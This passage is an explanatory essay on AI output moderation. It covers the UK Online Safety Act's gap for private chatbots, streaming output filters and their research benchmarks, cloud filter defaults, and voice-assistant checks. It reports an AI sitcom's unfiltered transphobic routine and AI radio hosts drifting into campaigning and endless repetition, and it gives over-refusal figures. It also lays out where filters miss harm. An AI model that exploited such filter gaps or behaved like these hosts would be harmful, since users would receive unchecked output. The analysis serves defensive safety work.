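Ofcom has made no ruling of its own on either case. It closed the BAFTA complaints because viewers must first complete the BBC's complaints process. At the end of March 2026 it held no decision or provisional finding, and it does not appear to have issued one since. After Glastonbury, Ofcom said it was "very concerned", as The Independent reported, and questioned the BBC. It then handled the live stream as "online material", for which it can give an opinion on whether the BBC followed its own guidelines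 but has no enforcement power. Its bulletin of 9 March 2026 (Ofcom (2026)) lists 258 Glastonbury complaints that it did not assess because they had not gone to the BBC first, seven outside its remit, and one that it assessed and did not take further.

On-demand programmes on iPlayer fall under the Code, so Ofcom had weaker powers over the Glastonbury stream than it would have had over a recording of the same set in the same app. Regulators tend to define their powers by type of service, which creates a difficulty with chatbots too, because a company can move content from one type to another by delivering it differently.

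### Chatbots under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom also enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, but by a different method. It describes its task under the Act as making sure that companies have "effective systems in place to protect users from harm", and it does not rule on individual posts. A company must assess the risk that people will meet illegal content on its service and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Its systems must minimise the time that the most serious illegal content stays up, and they must remove illegal content swiftly once the company knows about it. Services that children are likely to use have further duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, compared with a maximum of £250,000 for the BBC if it breaches the Code.

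Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, and whether it reaches an AI service depends on what the service lets people do. Ofcom set out the position in an open letter in November 2024 and again in early 2026:

| What the AI service does | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Lets users share AI-generated content with other users, for instance in a group chat | Covered, like social media |
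| Lets users build chatbots that other users can talk to | Covered, like social media |
| Searches more than one website or database to answer | Covered, as a search service |
| Can generate pornography | Covered; must check that users are adults |
| Only talks with its own user and does none of the above | Not covered |

The last row shows a large gap. The Act does not apply if a private chatbot, working only from its training, encourages a teenager to self-harm, though it would apply if the same words appeared in a group chat. This distinction suits a law about companies that host other people's content, but it makes little sense for the user, who reads the same words in both cases.

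The gap became a practical problem in January 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom asked whether X had assessed the risk, tried to keep illegal images from users and removed them swiftly. It said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. In February the government announced that it would extend the Act's illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers. Until such duties are in force, a service in the last row is covered by other law, such as data protection, but not by the Act.

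### Regulating systems and ruling on items

Duties on systems suit AI better than rulings on single items because of the volume of output. Ofcom spent most of a year on one documentary, while an AI provider may deliver millions of answers a day. A systems duty also gives a company credit for its precautions. Under the Act, a company that adopts the measures in Ofcom's published codes of practice counts as having met the corresponding duties. It therefore knows in advance what will satisfy the regulator, an assurance Fox never had.

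Glastonbury and the BAFTAs show the risk of judging a system by its arrangements. Before both events the BBC had identified the risk, held meetings, written down its responses and put qualified people on site. An inspector who reviewed these arrangements beforehand would probably have passed them, and might have praised the BAFTA plan. The faults came to light only because someone later examined each broadcast and worked out what each person had heard, thought and done. Ruling on individual answers is a poor way to control an AI system that produces millions of them, but investigating a few closely may be the best way to find out whether the system works.

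A regulator could also require a provider, without waiting for an accident, to run known breaches unannounced through its live system and record how many the filter noticed, how many it judged correctly, how long it took to block them and how long staff took to remove any that got through. The BBC could have run a similar test by playing an indistinct slur into the truck's feed at rehearsal. Such a test would still miss the kinds of breach that nobody had thought to include, so the next round would have to draw on complaints from users.

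## Filters that check AI text as it is written

The BAFTA editors had two hours to find one word. A company that streams a chatbot's answers has to find unacceptable text while the user is already reading, so it relies on an output filter, usually a smaller model that checks the larger model's output. The company has to choose the hold-back, the amount of text it keeps from the user until the filter has checked it.

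Radio's seven-second delay is a much better guide to how much text to hold back when it is counted in words than in seconds. Seven seconds of speech, at three words a second, is 21 words, or about 28 tokens, which is roughly one sentence. Assume again a model that writes 50 tokens a second. It writes a 25-token sentence in half a second, so a provider that holds back one sentence gives its filter nearly as many words to work with as a phone-in host had, and the user waits a fourteenth as long. A seven-second delay would hold back up to 350 tokens, but the test answers in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged 160. The model would finish an answer of that length in 3.2 seconds, and the user would then wait another 3.8 seconds for no benefit.

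### Three ways to time the check

The simplest design is to check the whole answer before releasing it. The model writes into a buffer, which is memory that the user cannot see. The filter reads the finished text together with the user's request, and the provider shows the answer if it passes. F5, which sells security software for AI services, has a product that works this way even when the customer's program requests a stream. Harmful text reaches the user only if the filter fails to recognise it. But the user has to wait for the entire answer, which takes 3.2 seconds for 160 tokens and 20 seconds for 1,000. The provider also pays to finish generating answers that the filter then blocks.

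A provider can also hold back a chunk, check it and release it. SentGuard, the filter that Yu and colleagues built, uses sentences as chunks and works while the model keeps writing:

1. The model writes the first sentence into the buffer.
2. The filter reads that sentence and the user's request. Meanwhile the model writes the second sentence.
3. If the first sentence passes, the user sees it. If it fails, the provider stops the model and the user sees neither sentence.
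4. The filter reads the first two sentences together while the model writes the third, and so on to the end.

The user waits only for the model to write the first sentence and the filter to check it. Yu and colleagues' filter took 36 milliseconds per check on average, so on the assumptions above the first words appear after about 0.54 seconds. Later checks add no delay as long as the filter is faster than the model. In a simulation with chunks of about ten tokens, pausing the model for each of 16 checks added 576 milliseconds to an answer, while checking as the model kept writing added 36 milliseconds at any speed from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second the model wrote faster than the filter could check, and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

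This design lets through text that looks harmless until a later sentence changes its meaning. If the filter detects the harm only in the third sentence, the user has already read the first two.

The fastest option is to release each token as soon as the model generates it and run the filter in parallel. The filter adds no delay, but the user sees everything the model writes until the filter flags a problem. The provider can then cut off the rest or retract the whole answer.

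| Design | Wait before the first words (160-token answer, 50 tokens a second) | What can reach the user |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer, then release it | 3.24 seconds | Harm that the filter misses |
| Hold back a sentence, check it, release it | 0.54 seconds | Harm that the filter misses, and sentences it passed before the harm became clear |
| Release at once, check in parallel | Almost none | Everything up to the filter's verdict |

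Models write faster than people read, so a provider can also check text before the reader reaches it. A reader spends about five seconds on the first sentence, and by then the model has written some 275 tokens. The provider could release the first sentence quickly, check the rest of a 160-token answer in one piece, and have it ready before the reader got there. For ordinary reading, speed and safety therefore conflict mostly in the first half-second. This approach does not work for people who skim, people who asked for code to copy, or programs that take the answer as input.

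### Judging half an answer

A filter that checks text as the model writes it has to judge unfinished text. A single token contains very little information, since "shoot" could refer to photography or murder, and the next few words usually make the meaning clear. Yu and colleagues argue that token-by-token filters therefore give unstable verdicts and too many false alarms.

Repetition makes this worse. Suppose, as an illustration, that a filter has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time it judges a harmless answer, and that its errors are independent. If it judges after each of 160 tokens, the chance that it wrongly stops the answer at some point is

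1 − 0.999^160 ≈ 15%.

If it judges only at the end of each of 16 chunks, the chance is about 1.6%. Real errors are not independent, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but judging less often still lowers the chance.

Experiments also show that filters trained on complete answers wrongly stop many more harmless ones when they check text as it is written. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested such filters by running them after every new token, as some existing products do. The largest, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), wrongly stopped 7% of harmless answers when it checked them whole and 37% when it checked them as they were written. The rates for the smaller filters rose from 3% to 12% and from 2% to 21%. Using a larger filter did not solve the problem, because all of them had been trained to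 judge finished text.

To address this, Li and colleagues trained on finer labels. They assembled FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 requests and answers with a label on each word. They first tried having a strong language model point out the harmful words, and also comparing a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it, but neither gave sensible labels. They then had a language model label each sentence, and marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in every harmful sentence as harmful. This method is crude because it also marks harmless words in those sentences, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot capture every nuance. The labels do show why checking an answer as it is written is feasible. In a typical harmful answer, only 46% of the sentences and a third of the words were labelled harmful, and they were spread fairly evenly from beginning to end.

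Their filter, the Streaming Content Monitor, learned two judgments at once: a score for each token and a score for the whole answer. A rule tied them together. If the whole answer scores as harmful, at least one token should too, and the training penalty for breaking this rule is

−log(1 − w + w × t),

where w is the score for the whole answer and t is the highest score of any token in it. If w is 0.9 and t is 0.2, the penalty is about 1.27. If t is 0.95, it falls to 0.05. The token scores thus absorb some knowledge of how answers turn out. After training, Li and colleagues removed the part that scores whole answers and kept the token scorer, which reads each token once as it arrives.

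The 7-billion-parameter version caught 97% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. It stopped half of the harmful answers within their first tenth, and on average it had processed 18% of an answer before stopping it. Harmful answers in FineHarm run to about 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. If the provider shows text immediately, 75 words are enough for an insult or a slur but may be only the preamble to a set of instructions. The right amount of text to hold back therefore depends on the kind of harm.

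The monitor stops an answer after flagging k tokens, a number the provider chooses. When Li and colleagues raised k, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where needless interruptions are a bigger problem.

Yu and colleagues also trained on unfinished text, but cut it at the ends of sentences. Their dataset, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with extra samples around the sentence where a harmful answer first becomes harmful. In one test set, a model trained only on complete answers recognised 54% of the harmful ones by the end of the first sentence. Adding partial answers to the training raised this to 83%. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within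 two sentences.

SentGuard also wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point, and as many as 15% in one of the five sets. Those error rates are high, though the alternatives were mostly worse. When Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a far larger OpenAI model, as a filter without special training, it caught about 66% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. Versions of SentGuard built on models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters performed almost identically on StreamSafe. Training on unfinished text seems to matter much more than general ability, so a good filter can be small enough to run on every answer.

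Some harm builds up over many sentences, as it did in the Bob Vylan set. SentGuard rereads the answer from the beginning at each check, so it can in principle detect this. Rereading takes more computation. On a 160-token answer in 16 chunks, the filter reads 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens instead of 160, unless it can reuse its earlier work. A filter that checked each chunk alone would need less computation but would miss harm that depends on earlier chunks.

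### Detecting harm and forecasting it

Most filters of this kind are detectors, which judge whether the text so far has broken a rule. The Chinese company Alibaba trained one, Qwen3Guard-Stream, on answers marked at the token where they became unsafe. A forecasting filter instead estimates how the answer will probably end. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that has just announced instructions for making a bomb. A detector may pass it because it contains no instructions yet, while a forecaster should score it as dangerous.

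Their forecasting filter, StreamGuard, learned from simulated endings:

1. Cut an answer off at some point.
2. Have four language models write four continuations each, which makes 16 possible endings.
3. Have an existing filter score each completed answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
4. Use the average of the 16 scores as the risk that StreamGuard should learn to predict at that point.

If 12 of a partial answer's possible endings are harmful and score 1, and four are harmless and score 0, its target is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. An opening word such as "The" gets a low target even if the rest of its answer is harmful, because most answers that begin with "The" are fine. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which can also stop an answer midway, were trained more simply. Kavumba and colleagues explain that each partial answer in their training carried the label of the finished one, so a harmless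 opening counted as harmful whenever the full answer was harmful.

Kavumba and colleagues compared 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 harmful answers. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the first harmful sentence, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and missed 4.9% entirely, compared with 7.9%. The improvement is modest, about 24 fewer misses. On harmless answers chosen because they share vocabulary with dangerous requests, the false alarm rates were nearly the same, 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The test provides little evidence about answers that start harmlessly and become harmful partway through, where forecasting ought to help most, because 91% of the 813 answers were harmful from the first sentence. Li and colleagues describe an answer of this kind, which explains that poaching is illegal and damaging,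 then continues with "However" and offers a guide.

A forecaster also stops answers for things the model has not written. If its scores are accurate and the provider stops any answer that reaches 0.6, four in ten of the answers stopped at exactly that score would have ended harmlessly. The balance between timely stops and false alarms depended on how Kavumba and colleagues combined the 16 endings. Training on the worst ending instead of the average raised timely stops to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%. Training on the best ending reduced false alarms to 4.1% but also reduced timely stops to 82.5%.

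Forecasting harm produces extra errors, but it is the only way to keep users from seeing harmful text when a provider shows text immediately. A provider that withholds each sentence until the filter has read it can instead wait for the harm to appear. StreamGuard and the filters compared with it reached a decision in 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, less time than the monitored model took to write one token in every pairing that Kavumba and colleagues measured.

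### What the cloud services let customers choose

Most companies that put a chatbot on a website rent both the model and the filter from a cloud service, whose settings include how the filter holds back text for checking. The three services below differ most in their defaults.

| Service | Default for streamed answers | Alternative setting | What the customer accepts with the faster setting |
|---|---|---|---|
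| Microsoft Azure | Hold back a chunk, check it, release it | Release at once, check in parallel | Harmful text may appear; the warning can come up to about 1,000 characters late |
| Amazon Bedrock | Hold back a chunk, check it, release it | Release at once, check in parallel | Unsuitable text may appear until the scan finishes; no masking of sensitive information |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Release 200 tokens, then check them | Check each chunk before releasing it | The user has already received whatever the filter blocks |

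Microsoft is the most explicit about the trade-off between speed and safety. Its *Content streaming* recommends the slower default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any application that cannot remove text it has already shown. It suggests the faster mode for internal programming tools and creative-writing assistants. In the faster mode, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters (roughly 175 words) of the offending content. An average answer of 160 tokens is about 120 words long, so it could be complete on the user's screen before the warning arrived.

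Microsoft's own sample shows the delay. A user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the filter for copyrighted text flags a 991-character passage after the user has received it. Microsoft promises to support customers who face copyright claims over its models' output, but text flagged after release may not qualify, so customers who use the faster mode bear part of its risk. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation from 2024, limited the mode to customers whom Microsoft had approved to change their filters. By 2026 the company listed it as available to everyone.

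According to the 2024 documentation, Azure also sent answers unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data, if the filter was down or could not finish in time. A radio station that has just dumped its delay is similarly unprotected, but its host knows this, whereas a company that never reads the error message would not know that the answer was unfiltered. Sending nothing would be safer, but then every fault in the filter would stop the chatbot from answering. Strict liability of the kind that the FCC applies to tower lights would suit this decision.

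Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, also holds text back by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this slower mode as more accurate and warns that in the faster one "response chunks may contain inappropriate content until guardrails scan completes". ("Guardrails" is the industry's word for filters and similar controls.) Chunk size matters as much as the mode. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), another Bedrock setting runs the filter every 50 characters unless the customer changes it. Fifty characters is about nine words, shorter than most sentences, so the filter often has to judge a fragment.

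The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes NeMo Guardrails, filtering software that companies run themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the default for streamed answers is the release-first setting, which sends text to the user before the filter checks it. The filter reads 200 tokens at a time, plus the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk to judge sentences that span two chunks. An average answer of 160 tokens fits inside the first chunk, so the user would have all of it before the filter started.

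Releasing text before checking it saves only the time the check takes because, as NVIDIA describes it, the software fills its 200-token buffer before releasing anything in either mode. Filling the buffer takes four seconds at 50 tokens a second. Microsoft says its own checks add about 50 to 100 milliseconds each time they run. If NVIDIA's checks take a similar time, companies that release first show readers 150 unchecked words to save a tenth of a second at most. Shorter chunks would save far more time. NVIDIA's sample low-latency configuration uses 50-token chunks, which take one second to fill, but it also releases text before checking it. A company could check these shorter chunks before release and still show its first words about three seconds sooner than the default does.

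Some products don't check streamed answers at all. TrueFoundry, whose gateway passes requests between a company's software and the AI models the company rents, runs its output filters only when streaming is off, because they need the complete text. Users normally have no way of knowing whether or how an answer was checked.

These defaults might affect how a regulator or court judges a company after a harmful answer. The FCC considered whether a station had used commonly available screening techniques. Azure and Bedrock both check text before release unless the customer changes the setting, so a company that switched to the faster mode has made a recorded decision. If it did so for a children's chatbot, against Microsoft's published advice, it could hardly claim the exposure was unforeseeable. But NVIDIA's default is different, and a company that left it unchanged made no such decision. A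 rule that required only "an output filter" would treat all these companies alike, so a useful rule has to specify whether the check comes before or after the user sees the text.

### A billion answers a day

False alarms matter more for chatbots than for awards shows because harmful answers are rare. Assume that a provider delivers a billion answers a day, that one in 10,000 is harmful, that the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones, and that it wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Then, each day:

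- Harmful answers: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100,000
- Correct blocks: 100,000 × 0.95 = 95,000
- Harmful answers that get through: 5,000
- Wrong blocks: 999,900,000 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000,000

A filter that wrongly blocks only one in 200 harmless answers can still make about 53 wrong blocks for every correct one, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's filters, which can stop an answer midway, raised refusals on the company's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that an improved version refused 0.05% of real traffic and used much less computing. Both versions mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That subject comes up in few conversations, so a filter that also covered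 insults, sex and self-harm would probably make more mistakes. The next table applies several false-alarm rates to the same billion answers, with 95,000 correct blocks in every row.

| Harmless answers wrongly stopped | Where the rate comes from | Wrong blocks a day | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | SentGuard, average of five test sets | 74 million | 1 in 781 |
| 2.3% | Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion parameters | 23 million | 1 in 241 |
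| 0.5% | Assumption above | 5 million | 1 in 54 |
| 0.38% | Anthropic, 2025 | 3.8 million | 1 in 41 |
| 0.05% | Anthropic, 2026 | 500,000 | 1 in 6 |

The two rows from research papers overstate how many false alarms a filter would raise in everyday use. Their test sets are full of harmless answers on dangerous subjects, while most people ask chatbots about recipes, spreadsheets and homework, which any filter should handle easily. The assumed 95% catch rate is probably too high, since people deliberately look for wordings that filters miss. Error rates also differ between users. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish, and warned that quality might vary in others.

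The FCC considered an over-zealous cut at an awards show less important than a swear word that aired. Many people would agree if there were one wrong cut per swear word. When a filter makes 53 wrong blocks for each correct one, whether it is worth using depends on the harm it prevents. Interrupting 53 conversations is acceptable if each harmful answer could help someone build a weapon. It is not acceptable if the harm is a rude joke that the user asked for, and the provider would do better to raise the filter's threshold or leave the subject unfiltered.

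A provider can raise the share of blocks that are correct by adding a second, more careful filter that reads only what the first has flagged. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful answers and clears 95% of the harmless ones. The provider then blocks about 90,000 harmful answers and 250,000 harmless ones, so more than one block in four is correct. The second filter reads only about five million answers, half a percent of the total, so even if it costs 20 times as much per answer as the first, it adds only about 10% to the cost of filtering. This setup needs some hold-back, because the provider has to pause the answer while the second filter reads it. The improvement will also be much smaller if the two filters make the same mistakes.

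How serious a wrong block is also depends on what the provider does next. If the model writes a new answer, or another model does, as Li and colleagues suggest, and the new answer passes, the user loses only a few seconds. Retrying instead of refusing would make most of the five million wrong blocks tolerable, but retrying too often would give a harmful request more chances to get through.

### Why nobody can sit at the button

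Broadcasters put a person at the dump button, and Fox eventually put several people at four. Assume again a billion answers a day, each taking ten seconds to write. The number in progress at any moment is

1,000,000,000 × 10 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 116,000,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. One operator for each would mean 116,000 people on duty at once. With 40-hour weeks, the provider would need about 486,000 employees to cover every hour of the week. At the $230,000 or so a year that one operating position would have cost Fox in 2006, the 116,000 positions alone would cost more than $26 billion a year.

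A human operator could not keep up with a model's output. A guest on a live show speaks about three words a second, which anyone can follow, but a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces more than 37 words a second. An ordinary reader needs 94 seconds to read the roughly 375 words that the model writes in ten seconds. Reading every answer once would occupy more than a million people at any moment and delay each user by a minute and a half.

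People can still check a sample of the filter's blocks. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds to judge a blocked answer, reviewing all 5.1 million blocks in the example would take about 5,300 eight-hour shifts a day. Reviewing a random one in 1,000 would take five or six, and would give the provider a good estimate of how often the blocks are mistakes and on which subjects.

Sampling is much less useful for finding the harmful answers that got through. In the example, 5,000 of the 995 million released answers are harmful, or about one in 199,000. A team that read 10,000 random answers a day would find one roughly every three weeks. The provider has to look where misses are likely, such as in conversations where the filter's score came close to its threshold or in answers that users have reported.

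## Live AI speech and an AI show on Twitch

A text filter can check words while the reader is still catching up with the model, but a listener hears each word as soon as it plays. The closest AI counterpart of a live broadcast is the sitcom "Nothing, Forever", which aired for weeks without any check on its dialogue.

### "Nothing, Forever"

Mismatch Media, a small art collective led by Skyler Hartle and Brian Habersberger, started the show on the streaming site Twitch in December 2022. It was a parody of "Seinfeld" that ran around the clock. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the dialogue, synthetic voices spoke it, and crude animated figures acted it out. By early February 2023, tens of thousands of people were watching.

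Each episode included a stand-up routine by the lead character, Larry Feinberg. VICE's *AI-Generated ‘Seinfeld’ Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* quotes the routine from the night of Sunday 5 February. Feinberg complained that nobody was laughing and suggested other jokes, including one about how "being transgender is actually a mental illness" and another about all liberals being secretly gay. He then gave up and thanked the audience. Soon afterwards, Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days without giving a public reason. The show's makers had no doubt that the routine was the cause.

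They gave two explanations for the incident. They first said that Davinci, the GPT-3 model they normally used, had started to fail and the show was cycling through empty rooms, so they switched to Curie, an older and weaker model, to stay on the air. They said that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but not with Curie. By Monday morning they had found a different fault. Mediaite's *AI-Generated Seinfeld Banned From Twitch After Character Gets Transphobic* quotes their statement: "We mistakenly believed that we were leveraging OpenAI's content moderation system." According to Gizmodo's *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark*, they had never put the system in place.

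Accounts of the fault differ a little. 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’*, a later interview with the makers, mentions missing moderation only on the fallback model. But Hartle told the Guardian, in an email included in the AI Incident Database, that the show had not been using the moderation system correctly with Davinci either. If so, the show stayed out of trouble for nearly eight weeks because Davinci happened to write inoffensive jokes, and the makers credited a filter that was not running. A disconnected filter looks the same from outside as a working filter with nothing to block. The makers could have found out which they had by feeding the system one sentence that it should block.

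The show's software wrote scripts in batches, and viewers saw a spoof TV guide when the next one was late, so they would not have noticed an extra second's delay for a check. The show also had only one output, so unlike a chatbot company, it could in principle have had a person ready to cut it off. Round-the-clock cover takes just over four full-time employees, which a network could easily provide but is far too many for an art project. Hartle told 404 Media that there was "no true keeping up with it".

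The makers promised to connect OpenAI's moderation system and look for a second one as a back-up. The show returned on 8 March 2023 with a new cast, and its new lead character opened each episode by writing a blog instead of telling jokes. Habersberger said he could not explain why they had replaced the characters. That October, two characters stood silently in front of a refrigerator for about four days. The show was still running in April 2026, with an average of eight or nine viewers.

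Twitch acted much faster than the FCC, which spent years on the Billboard awards case and never fined anyone. A platform can act the same night because it needs no hearing and no proof of fault. It also doesn't have to explain its decision, so the makers of other AI shows learned little from the suspension about what was allowed. A month later, a similar show based on "SpongeBob SquarePants" let its online audience suggest topics, much as a phone-in show takes anonymous callers, but without a broadcast delay. This led to a lot of sexual dialogue, and the platforms banned the show several times.

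### Four AI radio stations

A more recent experiment failed in other ways. Andon Labs, an AI start-up, gave four models a radio station each, with the same instructions, $20 and control over the music, the talk and the money. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes the results, which run into May 2026:

- Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed on a fatal shooting by immigration officers in Minneapolis, condemned the White House on air and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs.
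- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the story of a cyclone that killed 500,000 people with the dance track "Timber". Later it used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days.
- Grok, from xAI, read out notation from its own reasoning. It also repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days.
- OpenAI's GPT talked mostly about music and mentioned political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average. Each of the others passed 100 mentions on several days.

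Grok's weather message would have aired about 40,000 times (20 an hour for 84 days). An output filter that judges one passage at a time would have passed it every time, and probably most of the other material too. A standards editor would have noticed the repetition on the first afternoon. To catch it automatically, a provider needs a check that compares today's output with last week's.

Changing the model changed the programme, as it had on "Nothing, Forever". Claude's station apparently became more stable when Andon Labs moved it to a newer model, Opus 4.7, in April. After Grok's station moved to Grok 4.3 in May, only about 3% of the model's 5,404 messages contained any speech. Each new model is in effect a new performer, so testing the old one does not count as a rehearsal for its replacement. This was one trial with four stations, but it suggests that the risk in long-running AI programmes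 has moved from a single offensive line towards slow drift.

### How speech services check what they say

A spoken assistant, such as the voice mode of ChatGPT, leaves much less room for a delay than an awards show or a typed chat. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, an account by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani, explains that people hand over turns in a fraction of a second. An assistant that took five seconds to answer each remark would soon become tiresome. A provider may be able to retract text before the user reads it, but it cannot do the same with speech, because the user hears each word as it plays.

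Developers choose between two designs. In the chained design, one program turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and another program reads it aloud. Every check in the previous section works here, because the whole answer exists as text first. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends this design for customer support and for answers that need approval, and notes that developers can wait to generate speech until the answer has passed. In the direct design, a single model takes in and produces sound. It responds faster and can react to the user's tone of voice, but there is no finished text to approve.

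The direct design still produces a transcript alongside the sound, and developers filter that transcript. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a filter in the company's software kit that reads the transcript after every 100 characters and again at the end, and cuts the answer off if it finds a breach. OpenAI says this "often" stops unsafe speech before the user hears it, because speaking a sentence usually takes longer than generating its transcript. LiteLLM, software that sits between an application and the models it uses, can also check transcripts and end the session at once or after a set number of breaches, according to its *Realtime API Guardrails* documentation.

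Transcripts do not capture a threatening tone or an imitation of a real person's voice, so a service that checks only transcripts has the same kind of gap as the sound-only delay at the 2004 Super Bowl. A classifier that judges the audio itself could close this gap, but it would add another check that has to finish in time.

OpenAI released its current voice models, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, in July 2026. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report published with them, says that the system checks both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. It can redirect the answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI does not say whether the checks use the sound or the transcript. These steps resemble how a phone-in host handles a bad call, including the apology, which is the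 closest a speaker can come to a retraction.

### Generating speech faster than it plays

A model can produce speech faster than anyone can listen to it. Suppose it generates speech three times faster than the speech plays, and a filter clears each moment of sound half a second after the model produces it. After t seconds the user has heard t seconds of speech, and the filter has cleared 3 × (t − 0.5) seconds. The filter draws level when

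3 × (t − 0.5) = t, so t = 0.75.

The user therefore hears the first 0.75 seconds, about two words, unchecked. If the service pauses for half a second before it starts to play, the filter has cleared every word by the time the user hears it. The filter's lead then grows. Once the user has listened for five seconds, the model has been working for 5.5 seconds and the filter has cleared 15 seconds of speech, so it is ten seconds ahead of the user, compared with the seven seconds a phone-in host had.

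A broadcaster gets no such head start with a human speaker, because live speech arrives at the speed at which it plays. The equation becomes t − 0.5 = t, which has no solution, so the filter never catches up. The only remedy is to delay the broadcast, and the filter's margin can be no longer than that delay.

Feinberg's remark about mental illness shows the difference. It has 15 words, the first 13 of them harmless, and takes five seconds to say at three words a second. A model working at the assumed speed finishes generating it in 1.7 seconds, and the filter flags it at 2.2 seconds, when the audience has heard six or seven words. If a human comedian had said it live without a delay, the same filter would have flagged it half a second after the last word.

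Filters that check larger blocks of text take longer to catch up with the speech. At OpenAI's default of 100 characters, the first block is about 17 words, or 5.8 seconds of speech. The model needs 1.9 seconds to generate it, and the filter needs another half-second to check it. The table repeats this calculation for OpenAI's other settings, assuming a 120-word answer that starts playing immediately.

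| When the filter reads the transcript | First verdict | Words the user has heard by then |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 characters (default) | 2.4 seconds | 7 |
| Every 500 characters | 10.2 seconds | 31 |
| Once, at the end | 13.8 seconds | 41 |

After the first block, the filter stays ahead of the speech in every case, so only the opening words are at risk. A pause of 2.4 seconds would cover them at the default setting, but that is a long silence in a conversation. Running the first check after only five words would shorten the pause to about 1.1 seconds. A service could also fill the pause with a pre-approved phrase, such as "Let me look at that", much as a radio station plays a jingle. OpenAI already suggests set phrases to fill the silence while an assistant uses another program.

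Speech has one advantage over text here because the service controls how fast it plays and can track roughly how far the listener has got, whereas a reader can skim to the end of a written answer.

### Losing the head start

These calculations assume that the model generates speech much faster than it plays. If it generates speech only 1.1 times faster, the filter needs 5.5 seconds to catch up with playback without an opening pause. A half-second pause still protects the user, but the filter's lead over playback hardly grows, which leaves no time to run a slower second filter or catch a sentence that turns offensive at the end.

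An interruption removes the margin. According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, when the user starts talking, the service discards the speech it has generated but not played and begins a new answer. This works like a broadcaster's dump button, but with a much quicker recovery. Every new answer opens with unchecked speech, however, so a service without a pause would expose a user who interrupts ten times to 7.5 seconds of unfiltered speech.

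Generating speech faster than it plays gives a filter little extra time when the answer is short. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine and the assistant replies "Yes". The word lasts about a third of a second, so it is over before the half-second check ends. It also looks harmless to a filter that does not know the question, and according to OpenAI, the transcript of the user's speech can arrive after the model has begun to answer. A developer can make the model wait until a filter has read the question, which OpenAI presents as trading some speed for control. That seems worthwhile for a service that gives medical advice.

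Cutting speech precisely is also difficult. OpenAI acknowledges that its model cannot align the transcript exactly with the sound, so finding a bad word in the text does not show exactly when it will play. Fox's operator had a similar problem with the delayed feed. The safe course is to drop the rest of the answer and lose some harmless words, as radio stations do. In some set-ups the unplayed speech is already on the user's device, and the developer's program has to stop it. If the developer forgets that step, the user will still hear the flagged answer.

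Filters may have less time to check speech from the newest voice models before it plays than they had with older ones. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, and it decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or break in, according to *One model talks, another one thinks*. A model that may change course at any moment has little reason to generate ten seconds of speech in advance. OpenAI has not disclosed how far ahead of playback GPT-Live generates speech. If it is only slightly ahead, its filter is in nearly the same position as one on a live human guest. But GPT-Live passes harder questions to a larger text model and keeps talking while that model works, so the service could check the written result before anyone hears it.

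OpenAI's published tests do not establish how well the live checks work. The system card reports scores for the models' answers to deliberately difficult prompts, where GPT-Live mostly did as well as the previous voice models or better. The testers OpenAI hired to attack the models did so with the system-level safeguards switched off, which is a sensible way to test the models' training but does not measure how quickly the safeguards act. The tests therefore do not show how many words a user hears between the start of a forbidden sentence and the cut. The provider could measure this by running known breaches through the live system, as the BBC could have done at rehearsal, and recording what came out of the speaker.

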